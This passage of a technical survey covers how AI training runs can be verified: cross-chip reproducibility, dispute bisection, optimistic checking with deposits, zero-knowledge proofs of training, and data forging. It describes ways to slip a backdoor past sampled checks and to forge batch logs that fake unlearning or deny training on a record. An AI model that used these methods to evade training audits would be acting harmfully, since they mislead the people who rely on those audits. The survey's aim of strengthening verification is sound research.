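Adding up the sizes of the products for every sum would double the work, so the software first calculates a quick upper limit. It multiplies the total size of the numbers in one row by the largest number in the other, and the true total cannot exceed the result. If this limit is below 2²⁴, the chip keeps the ordinary fast result. Otherwise, the software tries tighter limits and, if those fail too, recomputes the sum exactly. On web text, 99.2% of the results needed no more than 24 binary digits. For attention and most gradient calculations, the software skips these checks and uses the exact method.

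With this method, the 200-step training run that had diverged between AMD and Nvidia chips gave identical weights and optimizer states on both. In another test, Rhyner and colleagues changed the number of AMD chips, or the way the work was divided among them, every 40 steps, and the result still matched an uninterrupted run on one chip. For larger batches, training steps took 12% to 60% longer than in ordinary 4-bit training but were still at least as fast as in ordinary 16-bit training. For smaller batches, they took up to 77% longer than in ordinary 4-bit training. Steps on source code took 16% to 22% longer than steps on web text.

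| Method | Models trained | Hardware | Time, compared with ordinary training | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged rounding, Srivastava and colleagues | ResNet-50, GPT-2 (117 million weights) | Three kinds of Nvidia chip, one at a time | 1.2 to 1.4 times (trainer), 1.3 to 1.7 times (auditor) | 18 to 96 MB per step |
| Fixed order, Arun and colleagues | DistilBERT, Llama-1B | T4 or A100, one at a time | 1.7 to 4.7 times | None |
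| Fixed order on a cluster, Donaghy and colleagues | Open-1B, full pretraining | 48 H100s | 5.2 times, or 6.7 with hashing | None |
| Exact sums, Rhyner and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, 200 steps | AMD MI350X and Nvidia GB200, up to four chips | 1.1 to 1.8 times | None |

The last column leaves out checkpoints, which every method needs. The slowdowns aren't directly comparable because each group used a different baseline. Open-1B looks worst partly because its baseline was well-optimized 16-bit training, whereas Arun and colleagues compared their library with ordinary 32-bit training. Exact sums look like the most promising route to low-overhead reproducibility, but nobody has yet shown that they work over a long run or on a large cluster.

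### Finding the first step where two trainers disagree

In *refereed delegation*, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described in 2013, a client gives the same job to at least two contractors and accepts their results if they match. If they differ, a referee, who can be the client, finds the first step where the computations differ and checks only that step. This requires exact reproducibility. Otherwise, two honest trainers using different chips would get different results after the first step, and the referee's result might match neither.

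Suppose two trainers, Alice and Bob, have each trained the same model for 10,000 steps and report different final weights. They agree on the starting weights. The referee asks both for the hash of the weights and optimizer state after step 5,000. If the hashes match, the first difference comes later, and if they don't, it comes earlier. Each question halves the range until only the first differing step is left, which in this example is step 6,224.

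| Round | Hashes compared after step | Result | First difference lies after step | And no later than step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | Match | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 7,500 | Differ | 5,000 | 7,500 |
| 3 | 6,250 | Differ | 5,000 | 6,250 |
| 4 | 5,625 | Match | 5,625 | 6,250 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 13 | 6,223 | Match | 6,223 | 6,225 |
| 14 | 6,224 | Differ | 6,223 | 6,224 |

Fourteen rounds are always enough, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384. A run of a million steps would need only 20. Alice and Bob now agree on the state after step 6,223 and disagree on the state after step 6,224.

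The search assumes that both trainers can produce the hash for any step on request. Hashing the weights and optimizer state of the 8-billion-weight Llama takes about 15 seconds on a laptop-class processor, so Arun and colleagues don't require a hash at every step. Each trainer saves a limited number of checkpoints, say 100, and sends the referee all their hashes at once, since 100 hashes take up almost no space. The trainers then re-run only the steps between the last matching checkpoint and the first differing one, hashing more often. In the example, they would re-run 100 of the 10,000 steps, and the referee would find step 6,224 in two rounds instead of 14.

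Saving more checkpoints reduces how much of the run must be repeated in a dispute, but takes more storage. With 20 checkpoints, each trainer repeats less than 6% of the run, and the saved weights of the 8-billion-weight Llama take up a few hundred gigabytes. With 100, each trainer repeats just over 1%, and the weights take up a few terabytes.

### Finding the first operation

The referee could settle this by running step 6,224, but for a large model it would have to receive many gigabytes of data and have a chip big enough to process them. Arun and colleagues narrow the dispute further. A training step is a long list of operations, such as matrix multiplications and additions, in the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer's update. Each trainer repeats the step and records every operation with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The checkpoint hash from the first stage is the root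 of a Merkle tree over these records, so the referee can tell if a trainer has changed its account since then.

The referee compares the two lists and finds the first entry where they differ. What happens next depends on the kind of difference:

- If the trainers recorded different operations, the referee looks up which one the client's model specifies.
- If the inputs differ, they must come either from the checkpoint that both trainers accepted or from an earlier operation on which they agreed. A Merkle proof or the earlier record shows who is lying.
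- If only the outputs differ, the referee obtains the inputs and recomputes this one operation.

Settling a dispute takes the referee about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The largest operation in a typical language model breaks down into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory.

An honest trainer always wins such a dispute, so the client gets the right result if at least one trainer is honest. If all of them cheat, the referee accepts one of the wrong results or, when they cheat in the same way, has no dispute to settle. The trainers therefore have to be independent of one another, which Arun and colleagues say requires a large pool of trainers who are unlikely to collude or to rent machines in the same data centre.

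This guarantee requires a second complete run, even if nobody cheats. With the slowdown from RepOps, two runs of Llama-1B take 3.3 times as much computing as one ordinary run on the A100 and 9.5 times as much on the T4. Arun and colleagues describe this as less than an order of magnitude. Two runs at the speed of the Open-1B run would take more than ten times as much computing as one ordinary run, even without the hashing.

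### Accepting the work unless somebody objects

*Optimistic verification* avoids a second run when nobody has cheated. The provider submits the result, usually with a deposit, and anyone may claim a different result during a limited *challenge period*. Allen and colleagues describe how this works on blockchains, where a smart contract (a program that runs automatically on the blockchain) settles the dispute and penalizes whoever posted the wrong result. Arbitrum and Optimism, two systems that process simple transactions off the main blockchain, work this way.

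A checker who has the same hardware as the provider and starts only after training ends needs as long as the provider did, which would be four weeks for Open-1B. The challenge period must therefore be that long, unless the checker follows the run as it happens or checks only samples of it. In the scheme by Srivastava and colleagues, the client calls in an auditor if it suspects foul play, but a client has little reason to suspect a well-hidden backdoor.

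Su and colleagues check samples and don't ask for bit-for-bit equality at all. In OVIG, their scheme for outsourced fine-tuning, the provider commits to its checkpoints, and then a committee replays a random few of the segments. Each committee member does this in three steps:

1. Replay the segment from its first checkpoint.
2. Compute the gradient on the same batch twice, once at the weights the replay produced and once at the weights the provider recorded.
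3. Compare the two gradients entry by entry, and reject the segment if the differences exceed a limit measured in advance.

To set the limit, someone replays honest training on a range of chips (ten models in the experiments) and records how large the differences get. Each percentile of the differences, such as the median or the 95th, has its own maximum, because a single overall distance can hide a large change to a few entries. Su and colleagues multiply the measured values by three for safety. They prefer to compare gradients rather than weights because later parts of the update, such as capping the gradient's size, can shrink a deviation before it shows in the weights.

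The tests on Qwen3-4B, a language model, and three other models covered shortcuts that save computation, such as skipping a tenth of each batch, and tampering with the input data. The committee's check caught all of them, and the typical difference was at least 700 times the limit.

In a harder test, an attacker who knew the rule pushed the model towards a chosen wrong answer as strongly as the limit allowed. With no check, this changed 86% of the targeted answers on Qwen3-4B, and under OVIG it changed none. Under a check that compared weights by l2 distance, as Jia and colleagues did, the attack failed for segments of one step but succeeded every time for segments of 2,000 steps. In the Qwen3-4B overhead tests, the provider trained only one layer, which had 24.9 million weights. Su and colleagues exclude attacks on the optimizer's state.

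For a run of a million steps divided into 2,000-step segments, the provider stores 46 gigabytes of evidence. With five committee members and 5% of the segments checked, Su and colleagues put the total computation at 1.143 times that of unverified training. That looks low, because five members who each replay 5% of the run together do replay work equal to 25% of the run.

Honest providers risk being penalized when the limit is used in new settings. When Su and colleagues set it on one dataset and applied it to another, it wrongly rejected 1.1% of honest segments in the worst case. At that rate, if errors are independent, an honest provider who faces 25 checks has a 24% chance of failing at least one. Under the rules, a provider who fails a single check loses the payment and part or all of the deposit.

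### How large the deposit has to be

If p is the chance that the checks catch a cheat and e the chance that they wrongly reject honest work, then Su and colleagues show that honesty pays better than cheating when

(p − e) · (payment + penalty) > saved cost + (1 − p) · V

V is whatever else the cheat gains if nobody notices. The suggested deposit for the example job is $493 if the committee checks 5% of the segments and $2,436 if it checks 1%. These figures come to about $24 divided by the share checked, plus the committee's cost, so they cover a provider who gains nothing from cheating except the saving on computing.

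The calculation is very different for a provider who wants to sabotage the model. Suppose a backdoor is worth $10,000 to the provider, and inserting it means tampering with only one segment and saves no computing. If 5% of the segments are checked, the chance of catching the tampering, p, is 0.05. Su and colleagues set e at 0.005. The payment and penalty together must then exceed 0.95 × 10,000 / 0.045, or about $211,000, for a job that uses about $24 of computing.

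### Why checkers stop checking

The arithmetic so far assumes that somebody checks. Suppose a volunteer pays $6 to check a job and receives the provider's $493 deposit if they find fraud. Checking is then worthwhile only if the volunteer thinks more than 1.2% of jobs are fraudulent. A volunteer who has checked hundreds of jobs and found no fraud will conclude that the share is lower and stop. Providers who notice this can cheat safely until checking is worthwhile again. Blockchain researchers call this the *verifier's dilemma*.

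If both sides act purely for money, the system settles at the point where a volunteer just breaks even. In the example, providers would cheat on about 1.2% of jobs. A larger reward lowers this share but never brings it to zero, because volunteers would earn nothing if there were no fraud. If a volunteer has to repeat the entire run to find fraud, the check takes as much computing as the training did, and the reward has to be correspondingly larger.

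OVIG pays its committee a fee that at least covers the cost of checking, whether or not anyone has cheated, so serving on the committee is worthwhile. But if nearly all providers are honest, a member who votes to accept without replaying any segments will almost always agree with the others and keep the whole fee. Su and colleagues assume that most committee members are honest and that participants try to maximize their payoff, but this fee gives members who maximize their payoff a reason to skip the checks that honest members would do.

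The client could remedy this by slipping deliberately false segments into the checks and penalizing members who accept them. Members would then have a reason to replay every segment, because they couldn't otherwise tell the false ones from real work. The client would need to do extra computation, and the planted segments must look exactly like a provider's. Arun and colleagues don't propose a payment scheme, but they say that trainers need to be paid both for the original run and for taking part in disputes, and suggest a dispute protocol for blockchain transactions as a possible model.

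## Can a succinct cryptographic proof cover training?

A succinct proof doesn't depend on at least one trainer being honest, as refereed disputes do, or on committee members actually replaying their segments, as OVIG does. The prover trains the model and computes a proof file of a few megabytes that anyone can check. To forge a proof of a false statement, someone would have to break a standard cryptographic assumption, such as the assumption that nobody can compute certain logarithms in practice.

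Cryptographers call such a proof *succinct* if it is short and quick to check, however long the computation was. If the proof is also *zero-knowledge*, a company can use it to prove something about its weights and data without revealing them. Allen and colleagues note that blockchain developers often call proofs "zero-knowledge" when they are only succinct.

Almost all of the difficulty falls on the prover. These proof systems handle only additions and multiplications of whole numbers, so the prover has to rewrite every training operation in that form.

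### Turning decimals into whole numbers

The arithmetic takes place in a *finite field*, which here means the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a large prime. Every sum or product is replaced by its remainder after division by p. Addition and multiplication are exact, so two computers that do the calculation correctly always get the same result. But a field has no decimals, rounding or "greater than" comparison.

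The prover therefore stores each weight as a *fixed-point* number, which is the weight multiplied by a fixed scale and rounded to a whole number. With a scale of 100, 0.37 becomes 37 and 0.25 becomes 25. Their product, 925, stands for 0.0925 at a scale of 10,000, so the prover has to bring it back to a scale of 100 before the next multiplication. The prover writes

925 = 100 · 9 + 25

and continues with 9. The proof also has to show that the remainder lies between 0 and 99. Otherwise the prover could write 925 = 100 · 5 + 425 and continue with 5.

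*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses a power of two as the scale and proves that a number lies in such a range by splitting it into binary digits. A value b is a binary digit exactly when b · (b − 1) = 0, which can be written as an equation in the field.

### Checking a matrix product with a few numbers

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, which these proofs handle well. The *sum-check protocol* lets a verifier check the total of a very long sum without adding it up. Suppose the prover claims that

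(1 2 / 3 4) · (5 6 / 7 8) = (19 22 / 43 50)

where the slash separates the two rows of each matrix. Call them A, B and C. Recomputing C takes eight multiplications. Instead, the verifier picks two random numbers, say r = 3 and s = 2, and mixes the rows with weights 1 − r and r, and the columns with weights 1 − s and s:

- Mixing the rows of A gives −2 · (1, 2) + 3 · (3, 4) = (7, 8).
- Mixing the columns of B gives −1 · (5, 7) + 2 · (6, 8) = (7, 9).
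- Mixing both the rows and the columns of C gives 121.

If C is correct, then 7 · 7 + 8 · 9 must equal 121, and it does. If the prover had claimed 20 instead of 19 in the top left corner, the mixture of C would have been 123.

This sum has only two terms, but a real one has thousands. To avoid adding them up, the verifier asks the prover for a polynomial that passes through both terms:

g(t) = (7 + t)(7 + 2t) = 49 + 21t + 2t²

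The factor 7 + t goes from 7 at t = 0 to 8 at t = 1, and 7 + 2t goes from 7 to 9, so their product g(t) gives the two terms, g(0) = 49 and g(1) = 72. The prover sends the coefficients of g, which are 49, 21 and 2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 121, picks another random number, say t = 5, and uses the coefficients to compute g(5) = 204. This must equal the product of the two factors at t = 5, which is 12 · 17 = 204.

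A prover who claimed 20 needs a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 123, such as 49 + 23t + 2t². At t = 5 this gives 214, and the verifier rejects. The false polynomial agrees with the true one only at t = 0. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at two points at most, and a typical field has about 2²⁵⁵ elements, so the verifier will practically never pick a point where they agree.

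For longer sums, the protocol repeats this step, and each round halves the number of terms. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, but the check needs only 12 rounds with three numbers each. The prover's extra work is proportional to the number of entries, about 17 million per matrix, rather than the number of multiplications.

At the end, the verifier still needs the values 12 and 17, which depend on every entry of A and B. According to ChainSafe, a blockchain company, the verifier needs to know nothing about the data before this last check. The prover supplies the values with a *polynomial commitment*. Like a Merkle root, the commitment fixes a large table of numbers in advance, but it also lets the prover later prove the value of any random mixture of the entries without revealing the entries themselves. Proving such a value is called *opening* the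 commitment.

The prover can also work without a verifier by computing each "random" number from a hash of everything sent so far. A forger could then retry with small changes, as with segments drawn from a Merkle root, but each attempt is so unlikely to succeed that retrying doesn't help.

### Functions that aren't sums or products

Between matrix products, a network applies functions that additions and multiplications can't express directly. The simplest is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Some earlier proof systems replaced it with a square or another polynomial, which changes the network. Sun and colleagues keep ReLU and handle it using the binary digits that the prover has already committed to.

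In four binary digits, −3 is 1101, because −8 + 4 + 0 + 1 = −3. The leading digit, s, is 1 for negative numbers and 0 for the rest. The output of ReLU is therefore (1 − s) · z, which is zero for −3 and 5 for 5. In the backward pass, the gradient goes through where the input was positive and stops where it was negative, so the same digit gives the answer again:

gradient before ReLU = (1 − s) · gradient after ReLU

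Language models use functions that are harder to split into digits, such as exponentials and square roots. For these, the prover uses a *lookup*. A public table lists every permitted input with its correct output, and the prover shows that each pair used in the computation appears in the table. The work grows with the number of lookups and the table's size.

### The backward pass and the update

Training also needs the gradients. Suppose a layer multiplies its input X by the weights W to get Z, and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to Z. Then

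gradient for W = Xᵀ · G

gradient for X = G · Wᵀ

where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. Both are matrix products, so the prover can use sum-check again. A training step therefore has about three matrix products per layer, compared with one when the model only produces an answer. Plain gradient descent finishes with a subtraction. AdamW needs squares, square roots and divisions for every trained weight, which means many more lookups and range checks.

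The prover must also account for every intermediate value the step produces. Cryptographers call these values the *witness*, which is far larger than the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model layer by layer takes about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total. The weights take 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

### Joining thousands of steps into one proof

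If the prover made a separate proof for each step, the verifier of a 78,000-step run would have 78,000 proofs to check. Sun and colleagues instead stack matrix products of the same shape from different layers and steps, and check them all together using a random combination. To make this possible, the prover commits to the values on both sides of every ReLU, so it can handle the layers' equations in any order. Stacking 8,000 products adds only about 13 rounds to the check for a single product. The commitments grow with the square root of the amount of data.

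Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, use *recursion*. After step t, their prover, called Kaizen, proves two things at once:

1. The prover has an acceptable proof that t − 1 valid steps led to the committed weights W_{t−1}.
2. One more valid step leads from W_{t−1} to W_t.

Checking the previous proof is a computation, so the new proof can cover that check too. Each new proof therefore covers the whole run so far, and the verifier needs only the last one. That proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 0.13 seconds to check, regardless of the number of training steps. The prover doesn't have to decide in advance how long to train.

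Proving that a proof passes verification takes a lot of computation, so Abbaszadeh and colleagues designed a recursion method specifically for sum-check proofs. It was 24 times faster than general-purpose recursion and had 1/27 of the memory overhead.

### What the first systems could prove

Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, started with logistic regression, a single-layer model that predicts a probability. Their prover took close to an hour for the part of the proof that depends on the data and under ten minutes for the final part, and the verifier took about half a minute. The model has no hidden layers, so computing its gradient requires no backward pass through a network.

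Kaizen and zkDL both prove the training of networks with about ten million weights, but at very different speeds. Kaizen took 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image classifier, with 16 images per batch. On 50,000 images, one epoch is 3,125 steps, or about 33 days of proving, and 200 epochs would take almost 18 years. zkDL reports under one second per step for an eight-layer network with 64 images per batch. At that speed, 200 epochs would take less than two days.

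These numbers don't show that zkDL is 900 times better. It runs on a graphics chip, and because it has no recursion, its proof and the verifier's work grow with the length of the run. The networks also differ. VGG-11 applies each weight at many positions in an image, so it needs much more arithmetic per weight.

Other systems prove only one property of each step. VeriDP, one of the provers that *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* tested, covers *differentially private* training, in which the trainer caps each example's influence and adds random noise to limit what can be learned about any one person's data. It proves that the trainer applied the cap and added the declared noise. Its developers report 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per training example on one processor core, for networks with up to 11.2 million weights, and memory is the main limit.

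### Proving the end point instead of the path

For some simple models, the prover can skip the steps altogether. In 2025 cryptographers presented such a proof at CCS, a leading computer-security conference. It relies on the fact that some losses, such as that of logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, have a single lowest point, w*. If the penalty is (λ/2) · ‖w‖², then any weights w satisfy

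‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / λ

so a small gradient is possible only close to the optimum. With λ = 0.01 and a gradient of length 0.0001, the model is at most 0.01 away from w*. The prover computes one gradient over the full dataset and proves that it is short, which takes the same work whether the training took a hundred steps or a hundred thousand.

This also stops a prover from training with many random seeds and submitting whichever model suits them best, since every seed leads to nearly the same weights. But it brings back a tolerance, because any model within the permitted distance passes. It also doesn't carry over to deep networks, whose loss has many minima, so a small gradient doesn't identify a particular model.

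For language models, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prove something weaker, namely the loss of the finished model on text that the auditor chooses. The order of the moves matters here:

1. The auditor names the loss formula and the range of acceptable values.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor picks the test text and sends it to the trainer.
4. The trainer computes the loss and proves that the committed weights produce it.

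The trainer can't tune the model to the test because the weights are already fixed. The auditor can also use the method to compare the model's loss on text about two groups of people, or to test a single passage, where an unusually low loss suggests that the model memorized it. The proof doesn't have to cover a backward pass, but a thief with a stolen copy of the weights could produce the same proof.

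For 512 tokens of text, Liang and colleagues report times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They timed each model's main operations separately rather than one complete proof from input to loss, so a full audit would probably take longer.

### Proving the training of small adapters

Proving the full training of a language model is out of reach for these systems, but *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), a popular way of fine-tuning, changes only a small part of the model. It keeps the large weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the model adds to W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a width of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers and keeps 16.8 million fixed. The prover commits to the fixed weights once and proves the update only for the thin matrices. But the forward pass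 and most of the backward pass still run through the whole model.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes VFT, the most ambitious scheme of this kind, whose proof is meant to cover the choice of data as well as the arithmetic. The provider commits to a list of data sources with their licences and quotas. A sampling rule that the verifier can check determines which examples enter each batch, and a private version of the rule hides which examples were chosen. The proof's equations enforce the AdamW update, and recursion combines the steps into one certificate.

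The VFT paper reports a proving time of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step for adapters of width 8 and 16 and inputs of 2,048 tokens. The final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes and takes under 0.2 seconds to verify. The paper presents these figures as results, not projections, but they are hard to assess. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, the VFT paper does not report the size of the base model, which strongly affects proving time. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* also timed six provers, chosen partly because their code is public, but VFT was not among them. VFT's speed will remain unconfirmed until somebody reproduces it on a named model.

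VeriLoRA, an open prover for the same kind of fine-tuning, takes 122 to 249 seconds per step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, according to its developers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports somewhat longer measured times on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, 253 seconds for a 7-billion-weight model and 327 seconds for a 13-billion-weight one, with 2,048 tokens each. Both are at least eight times VFT's claimed figure.

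| System | Model | Batch | Prover time | Prover memory | Proof size | Verifier time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression | — | About 1 hour for the whole proof | — | — | About 30 s |
| zkDL, Sun and colleagues | 8 layers, 10 million weights | 64 images | Under 1 s per step | — | — | — |
| Kaizen, Abbaszadeh and colleagues | VGG-11, 10 million weights | 16 images | 15 min per step | — | 1.63 MB | 0.13 s |
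| VFT, as claimed | Unnamed language model, adapters only | 2,048 tokens | 17 to 31 s per step | 2 to 4 chips with 80 GB each | 4 to 6 MB | Under 0.2 s |
| VeriLoRA, as measured | 7 billion weights, adapters only | 2,048 tokens | 253 s per step | 40 GB | — | 40 s |
| VeriLoRA, as measured | 13 billion weights, adapters only | 2,048 tokens | 327 s per step | 56 GB | — | 47 s |
| Liang and colleagues, final loss only | 13 billion weights | 512 tokens | 131 s per audit, in separate parts | One chip with 40 GB | — | Under 0.5 s |

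*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* puts VeriLoRA's slowdown at about 11,000 times for the 7-billion-weight model, whereas VeriLoRA's developers report about a thousand. The higher figure would mean that the ordinary step took 0.023 seconds, which isn't possible for the whole model. The forward pass alone needs about 1.4 × 10¹³ multiply-add operations, which take at least 0.09 seconds on the A100 chip used in the test. The ordinary step in the comparison probably covered just one of the model's 32 layers.

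If the proof also covered one layer, proving a whole step would take more than two hours. If it covered the full model, the slowdown would be at most about 1,400 times, in line with the developers' figure. But that would be surprisingly fast, since zkLLM, which proves inference, took 48 seconds to prove one layer's forward pass on the same type of chip.

VeriLoRA's verifier spends 40 seconds checking a training step that the same chip could repeat in about a second. A verifier with access to the weights and data would do better to replay the step, so unless recursion shortens the check, such a proof is useful only if the prover wants to keep the weights and data secret.

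### Where the time goes, and what better chips could save

In the VeriLoRA measurements, no single operation dominates. For the 7-billion-weight model, opening commitments took 47% of the time with a 64-token input and 26% with a 2,048-token input. Lookups took between 27% and 39%, and the share spent computing the witness rose from 4% to 16%.

The share of openings falls for longer inputs because opening the fixed weights takes about 11.5 seconds regardless of input length, while opening the step's intermediate values took 6.2 seconds for the short input and 54.6 for the long one. Longer inputs spread that fixed time over more tokens, and proving time fell from 0.59 to 0.12 seconds per token.

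The 13-billion-weight model needed 56 gigabytes of memory for 2,048 tokens, more than a 40-gigabyte chip can hold. In the cases the study measured, moving data between the chip and the rest of the machine took at most 8% of the time.

A chip that speeds up only one operation can't help much with this mix. If opening commitments took no time, the 253 seconds would fall to 187. One published design made sum-check about eight times as fast, but whole proofs became only 1.27 to 1.64 times as fast because the commitments became the bottleneck. Software tuning can also gain little. Four successive optimizations to zkLLM cut its proving time only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds, because some made it faster and others slower.

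*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reviews twenty hardware designs. Nine mainly speed up two operations that older proof systems rely on, and none specifically targets lookups. Only three were tested with neural networks, all image classifiers, so the speed-ups of several hundred times that chip designers report over ordinary processors are a poor guide to the speed-ups to expect with language models.

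The most promising idea may be to use hardware that developers already own. AI chips contain *tensor cores*, units that quickly multiply matrices of low-precision numbers, but most provers don't use them because field elements can be 256 bits wide. TensorZKP, a prover that does field arithmetic through small matrix multiplications, was about 36 times as fast as a prover that uses only a graphics chip's ordinary cores. If VeriLoRA gained as much, its 253 seconds would fall to about 7, still several times as long as the step itself.

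A provider could also commit to its intermediate states during training and later prove only a random selection of steps, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* suggests. By the sampling formula, 29 random proofs would have a 95% chance of exposing a provider who forged a tenth of the run. At 253 seconds each, they would take about two hours. The verifier wouldn't need to see the data, but a provider who forged only a few steps would probably go undetected, as with replay.

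### What forgers can no longer do

Replay forgeries exploit the verifier's error tolerance and its choice of which segments to check, and a proof of every step removes both. In a finite field, the next weights must exactly equal the result of the update, so the infinitesimal attack of Fang and colleagues fails. Zhang and colleagues' doctored images also fail, because the update computed from them would have to match the invented weights exactly.

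The joined log and the blindfold attack fail because no acceptable proof exists if even one step is invalid. A hired worker also can't skip steps or drop half of each batch if the statement being proved fixes the number of steps and the batch size.

A succinct zero-knowledge proof also reduces how much others have to trust the verifier. In replay, the prover has to hand over checkpoints and data, and a court has to believe the verifier's report. With the proof, the court can check the claim itself, and nobody outside the company sees the weights.

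A succinct proof does not rule out forgeries made of genuine steps. A thief who can declare stolen weights as the starting point can train for ten real steps and prove all ten. Fang and colleagues' assumption about how much computation a forgery needs also remains unproven, so a thief who found a valid path to the stolen weights with little training could prove that path too. But the thief would then have to generate the proof, which with today's provers takes far more computation than honest training of the same length.

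The guarantee also depends on the program that implements it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* tested a revised public version of zkLLM and found that the code didn't tie the proof to the values of the weights, and that a run with altered weights still passed verification.

### What the training has to change

The proof covers a fixed-point computation, but developers train in floating point, where the scale adjusts to each number. Converting the final weights to fixed point isn't enough to prove the training steps. Fixed-point and floating-point runs drift apart, as runs on different chips do, so the developer has to release the model that the fixed-point run produced.

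Fixed-point training can fail if the scale is too coarse. With 16 binary digits after the point, the smallest number above zero is about 0.000015. A gradient of 0.01 at a learning rate of 0.0001 gives an update of 0.000001, which rounds to zero, so the weight doesn't change. AdamW is harder still because it averages squared gradients, and squaring a small number makes it much smaller. The prover can use more digits, but the range checks then take longer. The field also has to be large enough for the sums. Adding 4,096 products of two 16-bit numbers can give a 44-bit result, which fits into a 256-bit field but not into the 31-bit fields that some faster provers use.

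The VFT paper reports a quality loss of 2% to 3% in *perplexity*, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, and at most 0.2 points on two standard scores for generated text. These figures are only for fine-tuning small adapters. The gap in final loss between Open-1B's 8-bit pretraining and an ordinary run corresponds to roughly 20% in perplexity. Open-1B kept some of its computation in floating point, so a fully fixed-point run might do worse.

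Liang and colleagues avoid the training problem by proving only the final loss, but they too work with a whole-number copy of the weights. Their certificate therefore applies to the copy, and the model the developer releases could score slightly differently.

The mismatch would disappear if developers trained in whole numbers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* argues that the training run could then produce the witness as a by-product, using the chip's fast matrix units, instead of the witness being recomputed in slow field arithmetic. DeepProve, a prover for model inference, already keeps the outputs of small language models close to the originals with 12-bit whole numbers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists as an open question whether such formats also preserve accuracy during training.

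## What can a valid proof of training leave unproved?

Exact replay or a succinct proof can show that a model's final weights follow from the declared starting weights, data and settings. But the developer chooses what to declare, and so can hide what the model learned from or get a valid certificate for a model that behaves badly.

### Replacing a batch without changing the step

*Data forging* means finding a different batch of training data that produces almost the same model update as the real one. Replacing the real batches with forged ones makes a log of training on one dataset look like a log of training on another. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), by Thudi and colleagues, introduced the idea. *Machine unlearning* removes the influence of a person's record from a trained model, for example after that person withdraws consent. A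 company that can forge its log can claim to have retrained the model without the record when it has not retrained it at all.

Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, define forging step by step. Write g(W, B) for the weights after one training step from W on batch B. Dataset D′ forges dataset D with error ε if, for every step t, D′ contains a batch B′_t such that

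d(W_{t+1}, g(W_t, B′_t)) ≤ ε

The checkpoints stay as they were and only the batches change. To remove a record x* from the log, the forger does the following for each step whose batch contained x*:

1. Draw a few hundred candidate batches at random from the dataset without x*.
2. Compute the gradient of each candidate at the recorded weights.
3. Write the candidate whose gradient is closest to the original into the log.

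A simpler variant keeps the rest of the batch and swaps x* for the most similar example of the same class.

Both work because an update depends on the batch's average gradient. Suppose a batch has 100 examples, the learning rate is 0.01, and the gradients of x* and its replacement differ by a vector of length 0.5. After the step, the weights differ by 0.01 × 0.5 / 100, or 0.00005. Larger batches make the difference smaller. Thudi and colleagues prove that if the forger can draw examples from the same source as the original data, the probability of a successful forgery approaches 1 as the batch size grows. In their experiments, they reached errors below 0.0001. They also warned of an arms race between forgers and verifiers.

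### Denying that a record was in the training set

Kong and colleagues used forging to counter *membership inference* attacks, which predict whether a model was trained on a given record. An owner accused of training on a record produces a forged log that omits it, which Kong and colleagues call a *proof of repudiation*. The forged log shows only that the owner could have reached nearly the same model without the record, but they argue that this is enough to raise reasonable doubt.

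The owner can prepare such denials for every record at once. With 5,000 records and 200 candidate batches, the direct method computes a million gradients per training step. Kong and colleagues reduce this to 1,500 by sharing each set of candidates among a fifth of the records and using each finished log for ten records.

They tested three image classifiers with 62,000 to 5.75 million weights and reported valid denials for at least 98.8% of the records in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. They counted a denial as valid if the forged model was close to the original and five membership attacks gave the same answers for both. This shows that the attacks can't tell the two models apart, but not that a careful replay would accept the log.

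Training on an unusual record is harder to deny. In logistic regression, the gradient for a record x is the prediction error times x. Suppose only one patient's record mentions a rare disease, and the model has a weight for that disease. Training on that record changes the weight, and no batch of other records can, because they all have a zero for the disease. Kong and colleagues prove this for batches of one and expect the same difficulty with outliers in general.

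### Do forged batches survive a careful replay?

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, by Suliman and colleagues at IBM and Trinity College Dublin, compares forging errors with the noise of honest replays. In its test, the verifier picks a random training step, and the forger must replace that step's batch with one that differs in at least one example. Every example must be valid, so an image must have whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255. The forger wins if the verifier's replay with the new batch lands within the tolerance. An attack counts as *stealthy* only if it wins when the tolerance is no larger than the noise of honest replays.

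They trained four networks with 1,601 to 5.7 million weights on tables, images and text, replayed each step ten times, and recorded the largest error.

| Number format | Largest honest error for one step | Error when forging a whole batch | Error when forging one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | About 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ | At least 10,000 times the noise | From 10 to nearly 100,000 times the noise |
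| 16-bit (float16) | 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7 × 10⁻⁵ | At least 10,000 times | Varies widely during training |
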